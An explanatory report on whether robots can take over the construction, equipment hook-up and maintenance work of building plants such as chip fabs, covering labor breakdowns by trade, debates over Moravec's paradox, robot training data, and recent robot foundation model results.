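# Can robots do construction, installation and equipment maintenance work?

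## What work does building and running a factory involve?

Building a factory means preparing a site, putting up a structure, and installing power lines, pipes, ducts and the machines that will make the product. Once the plant is running, people service those machines and repair them when they break. Robots have worked inside factories since the 1960s, and millions of industrial arms now weld, paint and move parts on production lines. But people still do most of the work of building, equipping and repairing factories, much of it by hand.

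Industry can grow only as fast as companies can build and equip new plants, so it matters whether robots can take over this work. If AI did the design and paperwork but wiring and pipefitting still needed skilled people, the supply of those people would limit how fast industry could expand, however good the AI was.

Robots differ in how much they decide for themselves. A scripted robot repeats motions that someone programmed in advance. For example, a welding arm on a car assembly line can make the same movement all day because each car body stops in the same place. An autonomous robot perceives, decides and acts without a person controlling it. In teleoperation, a person controls the robot from a distance and makes the decisions. These approaches are often combined. For example, a robot may work autonomously until it gets stuck and a person steps in, which roboticists call an intervention.

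Scripts suit structured work, where someone has arranged the surroundings for the machine. Unstructured work happens in varying surroundings that nobody has arranged for a machine, such as a building site or the inside of a broken pump. How structured a job is depends more on the setting than on the trade, and it is a matter of degree. Welding two pipes on a workshop bench, with a clamp holding both ends, is structured work, but making the same weld overhead, between a duct and a cable tray, is less structured.

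### From bare ground to a running plant

A semiconductor factory, or fab, is a useful example because it needs nearly every kind of work that other plants need, in very large amounts. Building a large fab takes 30 to 40 million hours of work, 83,000 tons of reinforcing steel, 785,000 cubic yards of concrete and 5,600 miles of cable, according to Herbert Blaschitz, an executive at the fab builder Exyte, whose figures the trade magazine Semiconductor Digest reported in 2025.

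Building a factory starts with groundwork. Operators of excavators, bulldozers and graders clear and level the site, while laborers and pipe layers dig trenches for drains and cables. Soil, weather and forgotten pipes make this work unpredictable. But the movements are coarse and the machine supplies the force, so the operator's job is mainly to watch and decide what to do.

Foundations need more workers. Carpenters build the molds, ironworkers lay and tie steel bars inside them, and concrete crews pour and level the concrete. Tying bars is among the most repetitive building tasks, although the worker has to move along with every tie, and machines can do part of it. *DOE NP2010 Nuclear Power Plant Construction Infrastructure Assessment* (Bubb, Carroll and colleagues, 2005), a study for the US Department of Energy, described Japanese machines that assemble flat mats and wall panels of reinforcement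 with about half the usual labor. The frame comes next. Beams arrive from a workshop already cut and drilled, a crane operator lifts them, and ironworkers catch, align and bolt them at height. Roofers and cladding crews then add the roof and outer walls.

*Closing The Loop* (Wachsnicht, 2022) describes how the American contractor JE Dunn divides a fab project into phases. The first phase ends when the building can hold a positive air pressure, which keeps dust out. In the second, crews run branches from the building's main systems to a connection point near each future machine. This is the main part of the work on building services, meaning the power, piping, ducts and controls inside a building. Electricians pull and terminate cable, pipefitters join pipe, and sheet metal workers hang ducts. Crews usually mount the process piping on racks in an off-site workshop and lift each rack into place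 as a unit, an example of prefabrication.

Installing building services falls around the middle of the scale from structured to unstructured work. The floor is flat and dry, and a three-dimensional model shows where each pipe should go. But the worker is often on a lift with both arms overhead, several trades need the same ceiling space, and the building rarely matches the model exactly.

Then the production equipment arrives. In a fab, this means some 2,000 machines, which the industry calls tools. Riggers and millwrights, the trades that move and align heavy machinery, uncrate each tool, move it across the floor, set it down and level it. The next step, hook-up, is connecting the tools to power, gas, water, exhaust and data. Blaschitz gave an average of 50 connections per tool, which would make about 100,000 in one building, though the magazine printed "over 50,000". Each connection resembles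 thousands of others, but its position and the obstacles around it may be unique.

Commissioning means starting, adjusting and testing the installed equipment until it performs to specification. Wachsnicht describes it as overlapping with hook-up, because the dangerous supplies come last. A first safety sign-off covers power and some gases, so that engineers from the owner and the tool's maker can begin setting up the tool. A second covers chemicals and further gases, and a third covers the highly flammable and toxic ones. Much of this work is done at a screen, but someone still has to find and tighten leaking fittings. Wachsnicht recommends planning the project backward from this stage, with the critical path (the chain of dependent steps that sets the project's shortest possible duration) running through the first tool's connection point and the commissioning of each system.

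The length of each stage depends on the plant. For a nuclear unit, a large industrial plant with unusually strict inspection, Bubb and colleagues assumed 12 to 18 months of site preparation, 36 to 42 months of construction and 6 to 12 months of commissioning and testing. According to Blaschitz, a fab in the United States takes about 38 months from permitting and design to first production, while a very large one in Taiwan takes about 20. Blaschitz attributed much of the gap to experience. Taiwanese drawings leave out half of what a Western drawing contains, because the crews do the work every day and do not need the detail. A robot would need to get that detail from a fuller drawing or from training.

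Maintenance begins when the factory opens and continues for as long as it runs. Technicians inspect machines, lubricate them and change filters on a schedule. This work is fairly structured because they return to the same machines, panels and parts. Repairing breakdowns is less structured. The mechanic first has to work out what has gone wrong, then reach it past whatever the builders put in the way, and the next fault will probably be different. Some installation work also continues after the opening, since a new chip design typically requires a new set of tools.

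### Where the hours go

Labor figures by trade only partly support the usual assumption in discussions of construction robots that most of the work is unstructured, though the figures are a rough test.

The best figures for a fab come from a forecast in *Intel plant will have a monumental impact on Ohio's building trades* (Columbus/Central Ohio Building and Construction Trades Council, 2022). It put the peak workforce for Intel's Ohio project at over 7,500 construction workers, including 3,000 plumbers and pipefitters (40%), 1,800 electricians (24%) and 700 sheet metal workers (9%). These three trades, which install building services and do hook-up, would make up nearly three quarters of the peak workforce. The council represents these workers' unions, and its figures count workers at the peak rather than total hours. The peak probably falls during fitting-out, in which case the figures overstate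 these trades' share of the whole job. Even after a generous correction, a robot that could only dig, pour and lift would leave most of a fab's hands-on work to people. Piping also tends to be the largest block of site labor in process plants such as refineries.

Electricians' share of the work is harder to estimate for data centers. *GenAI's Human Infrastructure Challenge*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, assumed about 5 person-years of site labor per megawatt of capacity. Electricians accounted for about 1,800 hours of this, or 0.9 person-years, which is 18% of the labor. CSIS linked the electrician figure to the dense wiring of AI servers, but it took the split between trades from government staffing data for nonresidential building in general, so the 18% cannot reflect any difference between data centers and other buildings. *The DATA CENTER Surge*, from the electrical workers' union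 IBEW, put the electrical subcontractor's share of the construction budget at 45 to 70%. The union has an interest in a high number, and a subcontractor's budget normally covers expensive switchgear as well as wages. Electricians' true share of hours probably lies between these figures, but neither source establishes where.

Trade figures leave out the supervision, engineering, quality control and owner's oversight that make up about half the labor on a nuclear project. *Evaluating Labor Needs for Fleet-Scale Deployments* (Stewart, Wilkinson and Krellenstein, 2026) cited estimates of 17.7 to 21.9 million hours of direct labor for one large reactor, and this other work adds a similar amount. The even split is based on an old cost estimate rather than timesheets, and nuclear projects need more inspection than a warehouse or car plant would. But every big site has such staff. Besides managers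 and engineers, Bubb and colleagues listed warehouse and payroll clerks, security guards, schedulers, inspectors and vendors' representatives.

The Construction Industry Institute (CII) puts direct work at no more than 35 to 45% of a craft worker's time on the job. The rest goes to things like fetching materials, waiting and walking. Combining this with the nuclear split suggests that perhaps a fifth of all paid hours are spent cutting, joining or fastening. The two figures describe different projects, so this is only an order-of-magnitude estimate. Some of the other hours also involve physical work, such as carrying pipe to the pipefitter, which is much easier to automate than the fitting. Time spent waiting for a drawing calls for better planning rather than robots.

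Errors also add work. In 2005 Bubb and colleagues expected an average new reactor to need 8 million craft hours if productivity stayed high. Stewart and colleagues estimate that the two new reactors at Vogtle in Georgia took more than 150 million hours, about half of it direct labor. That is about 37 million direct hours per reactor, more than four times the earlier figure. Stewart and colleagues attribute overruns of this kind to late deliveries, design changes and work that crews had to redo because of mistakes. Rework, such as tearing out and replacing a finished pipe, is unplanned and among the least structured kinds of building work.

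The premise therefore holds for the hands-on trades but not for the whole project, because a large part of the labor isn't manual. Even in those trades, much of the work takes place inside a finished building shell rather than on open, muddy ground.

### The labor of a whole economy

The researcher Damon Binder reached a similar division in 2026 by asking what labor an economy would need if it did little except expand itself. The calculation starts from US input-output tables, which record what each industry buys from the others, and replaces human workers with chips and robots that could do their work. Consumer goods and most services nearly disappear, leaving construction, machinery, electrical equipment and other heavy industry. Binder then broke the remaining occupations into activities using O\*NET, the US Department of Labor's database of what each job involves, and weighted each activity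 by the number of people who perform it.

More than half of the tasks either would be unnecessary in such an economy or could be done by a remote worker. Most of these were routine data collection, paperwork and coordination. Another 6% involved operating machines such as cranes and trucks, and 8% involved perception, such as reading an instrument, measuring a part or judging something by eye. The remaining 33% required movement and manual dexterity.

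Binder divided that manual third into three classes. About half is factory work, done indoors under controlled conditions. Field work accounts for 32%, and occupations that maintain and repair equipment, and often install it, account for 18%. As shares of all labor in this economy, field work is about 11% and the maintenance occupations are about 6%. Binder acknowledged that these classes are approximate. Factory workers sometimes repair their own machines, and much of what maintenance workers do is routine servicing.

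These percentages cover the whole economy, including mines, steel mills and the plants that make robots, which run for decades after they are built. A building project involves hardly any production-line work, so field work and installation make up most of its manual share. The 6% is a small share for the economy, but it matters much more to how soon a fab can open. The first and largest category stops being a constraint only given AGI, used here to mean AI that can do essentially all the work a person can do remotely.

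### Trade work as a set of basic actions

Occupational data can show that a task is manual, but not what a robot would have to do to perform it. Researchers have been trying to fill that gap since at least 1994, when Everett and Slocum sorted construction field work into 12 basic tasks. In 2026 Li and Leicht built on that list by recording the verbs, aims, tools and materials in O\*NET's task descriptions for 15 construction occupations. They did not consider what kind of robot body might do the work.

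*A Taxonomy of Construction Task Activities for Robot Workers* (Sakib, Peng and colleagues, August 2026) provides a finer list, TARCAT, of 41 basic actions, or primitives, such as "position an object", "take measurements" and "swing arm while holding an object". It covers seven of the largest construction occupations, including electricians, pipefitters, carpenters and roofers, but excludes heavy-machine operators. O\*NET lists 169 tasks for the seven, and 137 of these involve physical movement. The researchers labeled 30 instructional videos second by second, covering 59 of the movement tasks, and worked through the 32 others from their written descriptions.

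The main example is fitting flashing, the strip that keeps water out of a joint, to the edge of a roof. This task has three smaller tasks, the first of which is cutting the flashing to size. Cutting consists of four activities, which are measuring the length needed, marking the line, positioning the saw and making the cut. Each activity is a primitive, such as "take measurements", with its details filled in, so the same primitive can apply to a roof edge or a pressure gauge. A robot that had learned the primitives could in principle recombine them to do a new task.

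The videos yielded 643 labels. The largest group, with 278, was moving and positioning things with the arm, which is manipulation (grasping, moving, joining or otherwise handling objects). The second largest, with 114, or roughly one label in six, was problem solving, such as finding the spot to drill, choosing a tool or checking a roof for damage. The labels count occurrences, not time spent. Problem solving probably makes up a larger share of the work on a real site, because instructional videos tend to show a well-prepared job going right.

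Sakib and colleagues tried four of the physical activities, including hammering a nail and positioning a power screwdriver, on a small robot arm with a many-jointed hand. They scripted all four, so a person still has to make the decisions covered by the 114 labels.

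## Does Moravec's paradox explain why physical work resists automation?

Moravec's paradox is the observation that computers do well at many things people find hard, such as chess and algebra, and badly at things people find easy, such as picking up a cup. For a factory project, it suggests that AI will take over drawings, schedules and purchase orders well before it can pull cable or free a seized bearing. Automation has roughly followed that order so far. The reason is disputed, but the evidence now points more to a shortage of training data than to anything special about human hands.

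### The argument from evolution

The paradox is named after the Carnegie Mellon University roboticist Hans Moravec. In *Mind Children*, Moravec (1988) wrote that it was fairly easy to get computers to an adult's level at checkers or intelligence tests, but "difficult or impossible to give them the skills of a one-year-old" in perception and mobility. Other researchers, including Marvin Minsky and Rodney Brooks, made similar observations in the 1980s.

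In the early 1970s, AI groups at MIT and Stanford attached cameras and robot arms to computers that could already prove theorems. In *The Universal Robot*, Moravec (1991) recalled that the reasoning programs performed about as well as college freshmen, while the best robot programs took hours to find and pick up a few blocks and often failed completely. He roughly estimated that an average computer in 1991 was a million times more capable than a person at arithmetic, about equal in narrow reasoning such as chess, and a million times less capable at perceiving and moving in the real world.

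Moravec argued that our ancestors' survival depended on seeing and moving for hundreds of millions of years, so large parts of the brain became very efficient at both. Abstract thought is perhaps less than 100,000 years old, and people are still not very good at it. They overlook their skill at seeing and moving because everyone has it.

For the building trades, the argument runs like this:

1. The longer natural selection has worked on a skill, the better people are at it and the harder it is for engineers to reproduce.
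2. Seeing, moving and handling objects are very old skills, while calculation and abstract reasoning are new.
3. Electricians and millwrights rely mainly on the old skills, and design engineers and schedulers mainly on the new ones.
4. Therefore machines will match the engineers and schedulers before they match the electricians and millwrights.

The first premise depends on the idea that a machine has to do the job the way a person does, which scripted welding arms do not. The third premise is only partly true, because trade work also includes a good deal of problem solving, as Sakib and colleagues found. Apprentices spend years learning wiring rules, diagrams and fault-finding as well as how to handle tools.

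A skill's evolutionary age alone can't explain how hard it is to automate. Basic communication is also an old skill, yet computers exchange information far faster than people do. *Moravec's paradox and its implications* (Erdil, 2024) raises this objection and offers a more careful version of the argument.

Ege Erdil, then at the research group Epoch AI, estimated that the brain performs 10^14 to 10^16 operations a second, similar to a single Nvidia H100 chip, based on about 100 trillion synapses each firing 1 to 100 times a second. At one byte per synapse, the brain holds about 100 terabytes. The genome holds about 400 megabytes by Erdil's count, or 250,000 times less, so genes cannot specify the brain's connections one by one. They can set its general layout, its way of learning and some instincts, but people have to learn the rest during their lives.

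Erdil then compared this learning with AI training. A person lives about a billion seconds by age 30, so the brain's "training" takes 10^23 to 10^25 operations. The largest AI models use at least that much computation and far more data, but people still outperform them at many tasks. Erdil concluded that the brain must have better algorithms for those tasks. Natural selection would have produced such algorithms only for skills both old and very valuable for survival and reproduction. Perception and movement meet both conditions. Communication was of little value to an animal whose companions were bad at it, and general reasoning is too new.

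This also explains why the pattern seems paradoxical. Strong selection leaves people with nearly equal ability, and we tend to call a task hard when the best people are much better at it than the rest. Erdil drew from this a rough rule that AI should automate a task sooner when the gap between the best and the median person after equal training is wider. The rule predicts early automation for research mathematics, software engineering, novel-writing and much of senior management, and late automation for car mechanics, plumbers and surgeons. Dexterity protects these last three jobs more than working in person does, since teachers and pharmacists also work in person but need less dexterity.

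Erdil called the picture speculative, but its first half has held up well so far. By the end of 2025, language models were solving problems at the gold-medal level of the International Mathematical Olympiad. The rule also seems to apply to different tasks within a single trade, although Erdil did not use it that way. Mechanics probably differ much more in how well they diagnose a fault than in how well they turn a wrench. If so, AI should learn to diagnose a faulty pump some time before a robot can repair it.

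### Is the pattern real?

The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan criticized the paradox in *Fact checking Moravec's paradox*, a January 2026 essay in AI as Normal Technology, the newsletter he runs with Sayash Kapoor.

Narayanan's main complaint is that nobody has tested the claim. A proper test would take a fair sample of tasks, rate how hard each is for people and for AI, and plot the two ratings against each other. Researchers instead argue from the tasks that interest them, ignoring thousands that are easy for both, such as measuring the brightness of an image, and many that are hard for both, such as predicting stock prices. That leaves tasks like soccer, which is easy for people and hard for machines, and web search, which is the reverse. Anyone who looks only at these two groups will find that what is hard for people is easy for machines and vice versa, whatever the full set of tasks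 would show.

The objection predates the book that gave the paradox its name. Allen Newell (1983), one of the founders of AI, called it a "myth" that reasoning was easy to automate and recognition hard. He traced the myth to a split in the field between about 1955 and 1965. One group wrote programs that manipulated symbols and worked on games and theorems. Another built systems based on continuous signals and worked on speech and images. Each group had picked problems that suited its tools, and the symbol group thought the other's problems were intellectually trivial.

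Selection of this kind can undermine a general law, but robots still have difficulty with manual work, as anyone can see on a building site. Narayanan's objection means we can't infer that a task must be hard for a robot just because people find it easy. That has to be checked task by task. The trades offer a better sample than AI research does, because builders need all of their tasks done, whether or not researchers find them interesting. The physical tasks in the Sakib study would be a reasonable place to start.

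Narayanan also doubts the evolutionary explanation. When Moravec wrote that reasoning was easy for machines, the examples were programs like STRIPS, a 1970s system that worked out how to stack blocks. Such programs succeeded in closed worlds with fixed rules but failed outside them, because open-ended reasoning needs common sense. Even if reasoning evolved recently, it may be inseparable from the older abilities it depends on.

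On this view, the important difference is between closed and open settings, which is much like the difference between structured and unstructured work. It applies to movement as much as to thought. This explains factory automation better than Moravec's version does, because robots have been good at structured physical work for decades.

### Evolution, data or money

At least three things could explain why robots lag at manual work. Manual skill may be hard to reproduce because evolution refined it for so long. Robots may lack recordings of movement to learn from. Or companies may have had too little reason to pay for the research. All three could be true, but each has different consequences for construction and repair.

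If evolved skill is the main obstacle, the hands-on trades should all resist automation for roughly the same length of time, however much companies spend, until someone finds better algorithms. Excavator work would be an exception because the machines' movements are coarse. Electrical work and pipefitting would be automated much later, and repairs that mechanics do by feel inside a machine would probably be last.

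Some of the evidence for a lack of incentive comes from Moravec's *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (1998). Moravec pointed out that most AI programs ran on computers of about one million instructions per second (1 MIPS) from 1960 to 1990, even as computers in general became vastly more powerful. Chess was an exception because its prestige attracted IBM and other manufacturers, which lent their best machines. Part of chess's lead over robotics therefore came from sponsorship. Moravec also asked why anyone would tie up a twenty-million-dollar computer to imitate one person when millions of inexpensive people were available.

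If money is the main obstacle to automating the trades, robots should arrive first where labor is scarce and delay is expensive, such as chip fab or data center construction, and last in small repair jobs. More investment should also bring quick results. Investors are now putting a great deal of money into humanoid robots, which will test this explanation. If the trades are still not automated after several years of heavy spending, lack of money was not the main obstacle.

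In *Moravec's Paradox and the Robot Olympics* (2025), the robotics company Physical Intelligence explains the paradox as a problem of sparse data. People write down what they can put into words, so the web is full of mathematics and computer code. They rarely post instructions for how to move an arm while scrubbing a greasy pan, because they know how to do it but can't explain it. This explanation keeps Moravec's point that our oldest skills are the ones we are least aware of, but it implies that companies can reduce the obstacle by recording physical tasks.

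If data is the main obstacle, robots should first take over the tasks for which companies can most easily record many varied examples. Hook-up would probably come before breakdown repair, because a single fab has many similar connections but few examples of the rarest faults. Progress could also be sudden because, as Moravec noted in 1998, a company can copy what one robot has learned to all the others, whereas every apprentice has to learn a trade from the beginning.

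A skeptic's test gives some support to this view. In September 2025 the roboticist Benjie Holson published 15 household challenges for robots, expecting the hardest to take a year or more. Physical Intelligence's robots completed 11 within months, according to Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots, and they beat it*, a 2026 interview with Holson. Holson had thought that using a key or spreading peanut butter would require a sense of force, but the robots managed with cameras and more demonstrations. This counts against the idea that such skills need algorithms nobody has yet found. But Holson also warned that a different table, different lighting or another sock might make the same robot fail, and that each step toward generality seems to need about ten times more data.

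### How large is the data gap?

Robots have far less training data than vision-language models. In *Good Old Fashioned Engineering Can Close the 100,000 Year "Data Gap" in Robotics* (2025), Ken Goldberg, a roboticist at the University of California, Berkeley, estimated that a person would need about 100,000 years to read and view the text and images used to train a large vision-language model. Robots need video paired with the motor commands that produced each movement, and most of that data comes from people operating robots remotely, repeating each task many times. The largest such dataset Goldberg knew of in August 2025 held about one year's worth, and at that rate robots would take 100,000 years to catch up.

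Goldberg did not mean this figure as a forecast. It assumes that companies keep collecting data at the same pace and that robots need as much data as language models do. If 100,000 robots each recorded eight hours a day, they would close the data gap in about three years. But few companies will buy 100,000 robots that cannot yet do useful work.

The estimate also shows a weakness in Erdil's argument. Erdil argued that AI models already have more data than a person does, and inferred that the brain has better algorithms. The premise is true of language, but it was not true of movement. A 30-year-old has had 30 years of practice at handling things, compared with about one year in the largest robot dataset. So people's advantage in the skills that matter most in the trades could come largely from experience.

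Simulation is the cheapest of the three main proposals for getting more data. It works well for flying, walking and backflips, but badly for manipulation, which depends on friction, slight bending and the exact points of contact, all of which are very hard to model. An error of less than a millimeter can make a robot drop a glass. Tightening a fitting and seating a connector involve the same kinds of contact.

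Video of people at work is plentiful, and YouTube alone holds about 35,000 years of footage. But Goldberg did not expect computers to recover precise finger movements from two-dimensional images in the foreseeable future. Physical Intelligence is more hopeful and reports early signs that its models can learn from recordings of people. After training on a broad range of other tasks, its models needed less than nine hours of new data for most of the household tasks. This suggests the full 100,000 years of data may not be necessary, at least for short tasks in familiar settings.

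Goldberg prefers to collect data from robots already in commercial use. Engineers would use conventional methods to make a robot reliable at one narrow job, sell it, and use the recordings to extend its skills to similar jobs. Goldberg co-founded Ambi Robotics, which uses this approach, and so has a stake in it. The company gathered 22 years of data in four years from machines that sort packages, far more than the one-year teleoperation dataset but much less varied. Construction robots would need to start with a repetitive construction task and extend to similar ones, because data from sorting packages will not teach a robot to bend conduit.

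In The Robot Report's *Why humanoid robots aren't advancing as fast as AI chatbots* (2025), Goldberg called the trades "very safe" and said robots could not match the dexterity of construction workers, plumbers and electricians. He did not expect humanoids to live up to their promoters' claims within two, five or even ten years. The data gap supports caution about the next year or two, but it can't support a ten-year forecast by itself, because companies are trying to collect data faster.

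Roboticists are split over whether data will solve robotics, according to MIT CSAIL's *MIT roboticists debate the future of robotics*. Six of them held a formal debate on the question at a 2025 conference in Atlanta.

### Walking, driving, stairs and doors

Humanoid robots can now run and dance, although walking should be among the last skills they master if a skill's evolutionary age determines how hard it is to automate. In 2015, the world's best humanoids fell over constantly at a competition run by the US defense research agency DARPA. Quanta Magazine's *Why Do Humanoid Robots Still Struggle With the Small Stuff?* (2026) attributes the improvement largely to two changes. Engineers stopped writing equations for each movement and began training neural networks through many simulated attempts. They also adopted springy electric motors that could survive mistakes that tended to break conventional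 motors.

Computers can now largely handle driving too, though it relies on fast visual judgment, another ancient ability. Waymo sells rides in cars without drivers, and its remote staff still help when a car encounters something unfamiliar. Computers also became much better at recognizing objects in images, once a standard example of the paradox, around 2012, when researchers began using graphics chips to train neural networks whose main ideas dated from the 1980s.

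So some evolutionarily old skills have been automated, and those skills involve little contact with objects. A walking robot touches little besides the ground, as Deepak Pathak, who heads the robotics company Skild AI, pointed out about a video of a robot skipping down a sidewalk (Gordon, 2025, *Backflips are easy, stairs are hard*). Similarly, a car should touch nothing but the road. Picking up a bottle or climbing stairs is harder because a person constantly corrects the movement by eye. Simulation also works worst for contact, so these cases fit the data explanation better than the evolutionary one.

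The humanoid robots Digit and Atlas can probably manage a particular staircase or door, but handling all of them is harder. In March 2026 Quanta Magazine asked two leading engineers whether their humanoids could handle any staircase or doorway. Jonathan Hurst of Agility Robotics, which makes Digit, answered "Not reliably." Scott Kuindersma, who had recently left Boston Dynamics, the maker of Atlas, didn't think the problem was totally solved. Several of the researchers interviewed blamed poor control of force. A robot can partly avoid that problem by moving slowly, which is why Atlas handles car parts sluggishly even though it dances gracefully.

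Those answers may already be out of date for stairs. In August 2026, Figure's humanoid climbed a ladder without human help, according to Geekweek's *Przełom w robotyce. Robot humanoidalny wspina się po drabinie*. In the fall, nearly 90 four-legged and humanoid robots tried the 3,100 uneven stone steps of Mount Taishan in China (Thompson, 2026, *Robots smash grueling 3,100-step mountain climb in a world first*). Xinhua's *Humanoid robot navigates complex terrain on the fly* (2026) shows a Chinese humanoid climbing stairs and squeezing sideways through narrow gaps. These demonstrations show that robots can climb, but they came without published failure rates.

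Progress on doors seems to be slower. In *Mind Children*, Moravec described a cup-fetching robot that would stand at a closed door and knock until someone opened it. Nearly four decades later, Holson's *Benjie's Humanoid Olympics* still included harder challenges involving doors, such as helping a person carry a coffee table through one. On a building site, climbing and opening doors only get the robot to its work, and the connection it then has to make involves more physical contact than either.

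### An order without dates

Moravec's paradox gives no date for the automation of any trade. Moravec's dated forecasts came from a separate argument about computing power. In 1991 he expected that general-purpose robots able to cross rough ground, climb stairs and handle most objects would appear between about 2000 and 2010. With the right software, some would tune up cars and do detailed earthmoving and stonework. He thought they would need about a billion operations per second. By his own account, robotics programs had half that power by 1998 and it was doubling every year, so the computers arrived on time, but the robots he expected did not.

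Moravec's 1998 forecast has a similar problem. He compared the progress of computers to a flood rising over a landscape, with arithmetic in the lowlands, chess and theorem proving in the foothills, and locomotion, hand-eye coordination and social interaction on the peaks. He expected the water to cover the peaks within half a century, by about 2048. He estimated that matching the brain would take 100 million MIPS, or 10^14 instructions a second, and by Erdil's figures one AI chip now has at least comparable power. Computing power was necessary but not enough. His predicted order was also only partly right, because chatbots hold fluent conversations while hand-eye coordination remains difficult.

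Lists of what robots cannot do also go out of date quickly. In late 2024, Popular Science's *Why advanced robots still struggle with simple tasks* listed folding laundry and stacking blocks among those tasks. By mid-2026, Scientific American had headlined its interview with Holson "Robots Can Now Fold Your Laundry."

Holson cut his estimate for useful home robots from at least 15 years to at least six. He did not cut it further because turning a working demonstration into a product takes a long time. Waymo was driving on public roads in 2009, but Holson could not buy a ride until 2024. If a pipefitting robot took equally long, one first demonstrated in 2026 would not do regular work until 2041. Some jobs will probably take less time, because a contractor can close off a floor to other workers, whereas Waymo could not close the streets.

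## How do robots learn to handle objects, and how well do they do it?

Robots learn to handle objects mainly by copying people. Companies collect recordings of people doing many tasks, train one large neural network on them, called a robot foundation model, and adapt it to a particular robot and job with a little extra data. The best models now succeed more than 90% of the time at some short tasks after training on a few minutes of new data, but those tasks have little in common with pulling cable or tightening a flange.

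Many robot foundation models are vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and an instruction into motions. A newer type, the world action model, also predicts the next camera images, so it can learn from ordinary video of people.

### From a demonstration to a movement

A training example for a robot is usually a recording of someone doing a task, as Potter explains in *How to Train Your Robot* (2026). One common way to make such a recording is teleoperation, in which a person moves a set of controls and a pair of robot arms follows, for example to pour water from a pitcher into a glass. A computer stores the camera images, the robot's joint positions and the motions the person commands. NVIDIA asks developers who adapt its GR00T N1 model to supply the same three things, which it calls video, state and action. A vision-language-action model also needs a written instruction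 for each recording, such as "fill the glass".

In training, the network receives the images, instruction and joint positions from one moment of a recording and predicts what the robot should do next. The computer compares the prediction with what the person did, then adjusts the network's parameters slightly to reduce the difference. It repeats this for a huge number of moments. Roboticists call this method behavioral cloning.

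Developers usually build the network from a model that has already learned from images and text on the web, so it can tell a wrench from a hammer before robot training begins. NVIDIA built GR00T 1.7 on a small vision-language model of this kind, then trained it on about 32,000 hours of robot demonstrations and first-person video of people, plus about 8,000 hours from simulation.

Developers also mix recordings from different robots. Physical Intelligence trained its π0.5 model on data from many sources, including simpler robots with only one arm or no wheels. The company wanted the model to learn movements as well as the steps of a job and where objects belong.

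The network outputs a short sequence of motions, often lasting about a second. The robot carries out some or all of the sequence and takes new pictures, and the network predicts again. Predicting a whole sequence gives smoother movement than choosing each joint position separately.

Many models generate motions by diffusion or a similar process. During training, the computer adds random noise to a recorded motion and the network learns to remove it. In use, the network starts from pure noise and removes it in a few steps until a usable motion remains. If half the demonstrators reached around a pipe on the left and half on the right, a simpler network trained to output the average motion would steer the arm into the pipe, while diffusion lets the network pick one side.

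Fine-tuning adapts the finished model to a new job, using the same training process on a much smaller set of recordings. In October 2026 Physical Intelligence began letting other companies fine-tune its latest models. Physical Intelligence's *Frontier Models for Every Robot* (2026) describes its partners' routine: collect demonstrations, train, test on the robot, and use the failures to choose what to record next. The robot maker Almond spent four days on this loop before its two-armed robot could deburr spacers (remove the rough edges left by machining). Another partner, Actor, runs a wheel loader in Utah that fills dump trucks with nobody in the cab.

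Most of these robots sent camera images to a model in the cloud and received motion commands back, and some had trouble with their network connections. That could be a nuisance on a building site, where coverage is often poor until late in the project.

Teleoperation is expensive because every hour of data takes an hour of both a robot's and a person's time. The operator often can't feel what the robot is touching, so the recordings are weakest for delicate work. As Potter understands it, only a fraction of the recordings end up being useful. One cheaper substitute is a handheld gripper fitted with sensors, which records a person's movements without a robot, and a head-mounted camera is cheaper still.

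### Practice with rewards

A robot that learns by copying demonstrations gets few examples of how to recover from a mistake, because good demonstrations contain few mistakes. If the gripper drifts a centimeter off course, the camera images stop resembling the training data, the network's next prediction gets worse, and the errors build up.

Reinforcement learning addresses this by having the robot practice the task for rewards. A successful attempt might earn a reward of 1 and a failed one 0. Since the reward comes only at the end, a second network often estimates the chance of success at each moment. If a motion raises the estimated chance of seating a connector from 60% to 80%, training makes that motion more likely in similar situations. If the chance falls to 40% instead, training makes the motion less likely. Over many attempts, the robot can find corrections that no demonstrator showed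 it, and sometimes faster ways to do the job.

Practice on real hardware is slow. Jim Fan, a research director at NVIDIA, attributes this to time, wear, safety and resets, according to The Decoder's *Nvidia's DreamDojo is an open source world model for robot training*. Resets, which return the task to its starting state, are especially inconvenient in the trades. When a robot is learning to tighten a fitting, someone has to loosen it after every success, and practice at cutting pipe requires a continual supply of new pipe.

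### What the Robot Olympics measured

Holson's 15 household challenges were a useful test because Physical Intelligence, the company that attempted them, had not chosen them. It fine-tuned its latest model on each task. According to press reports, the robot completed 11. The company's own account describes ten successes, or 11 including a peeled orange, which the company did not count because the robot used a metal tool and the rules did not allow one.

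The robots succeeded in 52% of their attempts at the challenges on average, and the company called their behavior "often not consistent". They scored 72% for progress, which gives credit for partly finished tasks. A robot that fails about half the time would be useless to a contractor, but the company had not tried to maximize the success rate. For example, it left out practice with rewards, which it had used elsewhere to improve reliability and speed.

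For comparison, the company trained an ordinary vision-language model, which had not been through its robot training, on the same task data. That model failed at every task and averaged 9% progress. Nearly all of the robot's ability therefore came from the earlier broad training rather than the few hours of demonstrations. This suggests that a company in the building trades would not need a huge dataset for every type of valve or bracket, as long as the underlying model had already been trained on a broad range of similar movements.

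The setup was a little easier than Holson's in some ways. The robot picked its key up from a table, whereas Holson had a person hand it over, and some tasks used arms fixed in place. The gripper was too wide to fit inside a shirt sleeve, so the company skipped that challenge and had the robot turn a sock inside out instead, which took about eight hours of data.

The coffee-table challenge on Holson's harder list adds a heavy object and a partner whose pushes and pulls the robot must respond to. Two workers moving a length of duct have much the same problem.

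### Vision-language-action models a year later

The newest vision-language-action models do better, although companies report their results in ways that are hard to compare. Physical Intelligence's π0.7 folded clothes with two industrial arms after learning to fold only on much smaller, hobby-grade hardware, according to MoveTheNeedle.news' *Physical Intelligence* (2026). The model had used the industrial arms for other tasks but had not been trained on any demonstrations of folding with them. This is an example of transfer, which means success with objects, places or tasks that were not in the training data. Transfer would matter a great deal on building sites, because contractors will probably use many types of robot and won't want to teach each one separately.

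On November 10, 2026, Google DeepMind released Gemini Robotics 2.5, which Parada describes in *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026) as the company's most capable vision-language-action model. Google tested it on more than 200 tasks. Its success rates were 30 to 100% higher than an earlier model's, depending on the type of task, and the robots worked 20 to 30% faster, according to 智东西's *谷歌端出最强机器人VLA！奔驰车间实测，干活成功率96%* (2026).

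The model improved a lot on individual tasks that involve prolonged contact. Its success rate rose from 0% to 93% at closing a toolbox lid, and from 29% to 75% at taking down a hanging mug and putting it on a table. At sweeping trash into a dustpan with a brush, it rose from 0% to 52%, so the robot still failed nearly half the time with a simple hand tool.

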